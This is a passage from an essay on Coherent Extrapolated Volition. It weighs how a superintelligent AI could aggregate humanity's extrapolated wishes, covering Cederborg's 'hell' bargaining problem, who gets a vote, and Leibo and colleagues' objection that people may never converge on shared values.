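Suppose only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might pass a rule that let anyone do anything with their own computers, including creating conscious minds and torturing them. They would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent from the next version of the procedure. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but would not adjust CEV to prevent it because, in his view, programmers who change the procedure until they like the result are taking over the world. He allowed them to switch CEV off, or to leave that decision to a Last Judge.

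He also questioned the pessimism behind the example. Anyone who thinks other people are rotten must be judging them by a better standard, which a human mind produced. Extrapolation is supposed to draw on the part of a person that looks at a nasty outcome and rejects it. His argument shows that some people have such a standard, but not that most would follow it if they could be cruel without consequences.

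Arbital proposes a check on the combined result. The program first works out the CEV of everyone alive. It then works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. This second CEV can accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If it rejects the result, the program extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if they held unchecked power. The contributors' CEV can accept or reject this new result too, and a second rejection shuts the system down.

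A would-be tyrant has little reason to complain about the second stage. If he thinks it is acceptable to act without regard for others, he can't object when others leave out the part of him that thinks so. But the scheme gives contributors a veto that Fred, who has never heard of AI, doesn't have. It also protects the artificial minds only if the contributors turn out to be unselfish.

### Bargaining with people who want a hell

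Arbital also suggests that Bostrom's parliament could settle disagreements between people, this time with a delegate for each person instead of for each version of one person. Delegates can spend most of their influence on what matters most to them, so a small number of vegans could probably protect animals, because few other people would care much about being allowed to hurt animals.

The delegates bargain as if a lottery among the votes would decide the outcome, although the parliament doesn't hold one. This gives a minority something to trade with. It also means that if the delegates can't agree, each has to consider the chance that a randomly chosen person will become dictator.

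Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this starting point gives enormous power to people who sincerely want others to suffer. In a note on Arbital, Yudkowsky put the problem into numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of people want a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0 and hell is worth −100, the starting point is worth this much to everyone else:

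0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

The other 99 per cent would therefore do better to accept a deal worth 0, in which the 1 per cent take the entire future for themselves and agree not to create a hell. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the starting point would be worth −9.01, and the majority would accept even a future nine times as bad as heaven is good. More generally, if hell is *h* times as bad, the starting point falls below zero once the share of such people exceeds 1/(1 + *h*). If *h* is a million, about 8,000 people out of 8 billion would be enough.

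In Cederborg's example, fanatics believe that heretics deserve to suffer. The heretics' delegates vote for a lesser punishment because they fear a small chance of the maximum one. The lesser punishment can still be appalling, because a very clever AI can always think of something far worse to compare it with. A rule against threats wouldn't help, because the fanatics would carry out the maximum punishment if they could.

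Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg proposes giving each person influence over preferences that concern them. For example, the system would count Fred's preference about Steve only if it reflected concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it, and the same rule would apply to everybody. The system would then ignore Fred's wish to kill Steve, even if his hatred survived extrapolation, and the fanatics would have nothing to bargain with.

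Yudkowsky's numbers are an argument only against the random-dictator starting point. If the alternative to a deal were an outcome worth 0, the majority would refuse any deal worth less. But Cederborg warns that simply dropping the imaginary lottery would let any solid majority do whatever it liked. He also objects more broadly that under any system that does what a group wants, Steve has almost no control over which wishes about him the system adopts. Better bargaining rules wouldn't solve this, because Steve would still be one person among billions.

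Deciding which wishes are about Steve would be hard. A law against theft concerns Steve if he is a thief, and he might not approve of it. A fanatic who believes that pain will save Steve's soul could claim to care about Steve's well-being, and the program would need a theory of well-being to reject that claim. The rule also would not protect minds that a selfish majority might create later, unless it covered them too.

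### Who gets a vote

CEV would extrapolate every living human, including infants and members of uncontacted tribes, but not animals or the dead. Arbital, like Yudkowsky and Soares, treats the living as the obvious default for people who might otherwise fight over the AI. If people would, on reflection, want to include mammals, their extrapolated volitions can add mammals later. Including mammals from the start might make a mistake permanent, since extrapolated animals might want very strange things.

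Critics reply that this leaves animals' interests dependent on how much humans turn out to care about them. Few people would accept a CEV of men alone, even if told that men would look after women after enough thought. Arbital concedes that the worries about mistakes and strange wishes would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, so it relies mainly on the need to avoid conflict. But neither animals nor infants can start a fight over who controls an AI, and Arbital includes infants partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind. That reason seems to apply to animals as well.

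Even among humans, whom to include and how to weight their votes may be less obvious than Arbital suggests. A commenter on the page pointed out that a rich person might want votes weighted by present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. Equal votes also seem unlikely to stop researchers, investors and regulators from fighting over the AI, since almost all of them would lose much of their influence.

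### Whether there is a shared target to find

Some researchers doubt that people's deepest wishes would agree on much, no matter whose wishes are included. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) describe CEV as a search for humanity's hidden goal. They object that it treats moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They follow the philosopher Michael Walzer in holding that people have "thick" moralities, full of the detail of a particular culture, and can't tell from within their own culture which parts others share. Any morality that could please everyone would have to be very "thin", with little of that detail.

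In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would come to agree. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They argue that some disagreements persist however much education or time people have. For example, cultures differ over whether fairness means equal shares, or shares according to need, effort or rank. Societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Leibo and colleagues want AI to work the same way, with communities adapting their own systems and many separate bodies sharing authority over them.

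Yudkowsky assumed less agreement than this criticism suggests. He thought a single unifying moral theory "quite unlikely" and accepted that there might be nothing humanity could be said to want. In that case, the program could try extrapolating further or taking the steps in a different order, but if that didn't work, it should fail rather than force an answer. If people agreed only that they didn't want to die, CEV would act on that and leave the rest to them.

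The 2024 paper also discusses Yudkowsky's story in which al-Qaeda programmers ask what advice they would give an atheist building a superintelligence. In Leibo and colleagues' reading, both sides end up agreeing on one extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's essay, they agree only on a procedure, and the programmers still expect that procedure to lead everyone to Islam. Arbital makes a similar point with two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept the same experimental method.

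That is a good reply to the charge that CEV needs everyone to share a goal. It is less convincing as a defence of the procedure because, as Leibo and colleagues argue, communities also disagree about what counts as a good argument. Some trust experiments, while others trust scripture or their elders. A believer who thinks revelation matters more than extra thinking time has no obvious reason to accept a test based on what people would want if they "thought faster". Leibo and colleagues say that even preventing human extinction becomes controversial once somebody has to decide how much to spend on it and what to go without.

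The two sides also imagine different futures. Yudkowsky was planning for one system powerful enough to override every court and legislature. Someone has to choose what such a system does, even if the choice is to leave human institutions alone, which is an answer CEV could return. Leibo and colleagues want to keep any one system or group from becoming that powerful. In that case, how people with different values can live together matters more than what they would all want.

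Leibo and colleagues' approach would protect Ana from the rest of humanity better than from her own community. A community that adapts an AI to its own norms can also use it to keep members from learning about other ways to live. The monastery's AI, for example, might never mention cooking or gardening to the orphan monk. Leibo and colleagues accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can support terrible practices such as slavery. A program designed to follow what the monk himself would want if he knew more would have a reason to tell him about the garden.
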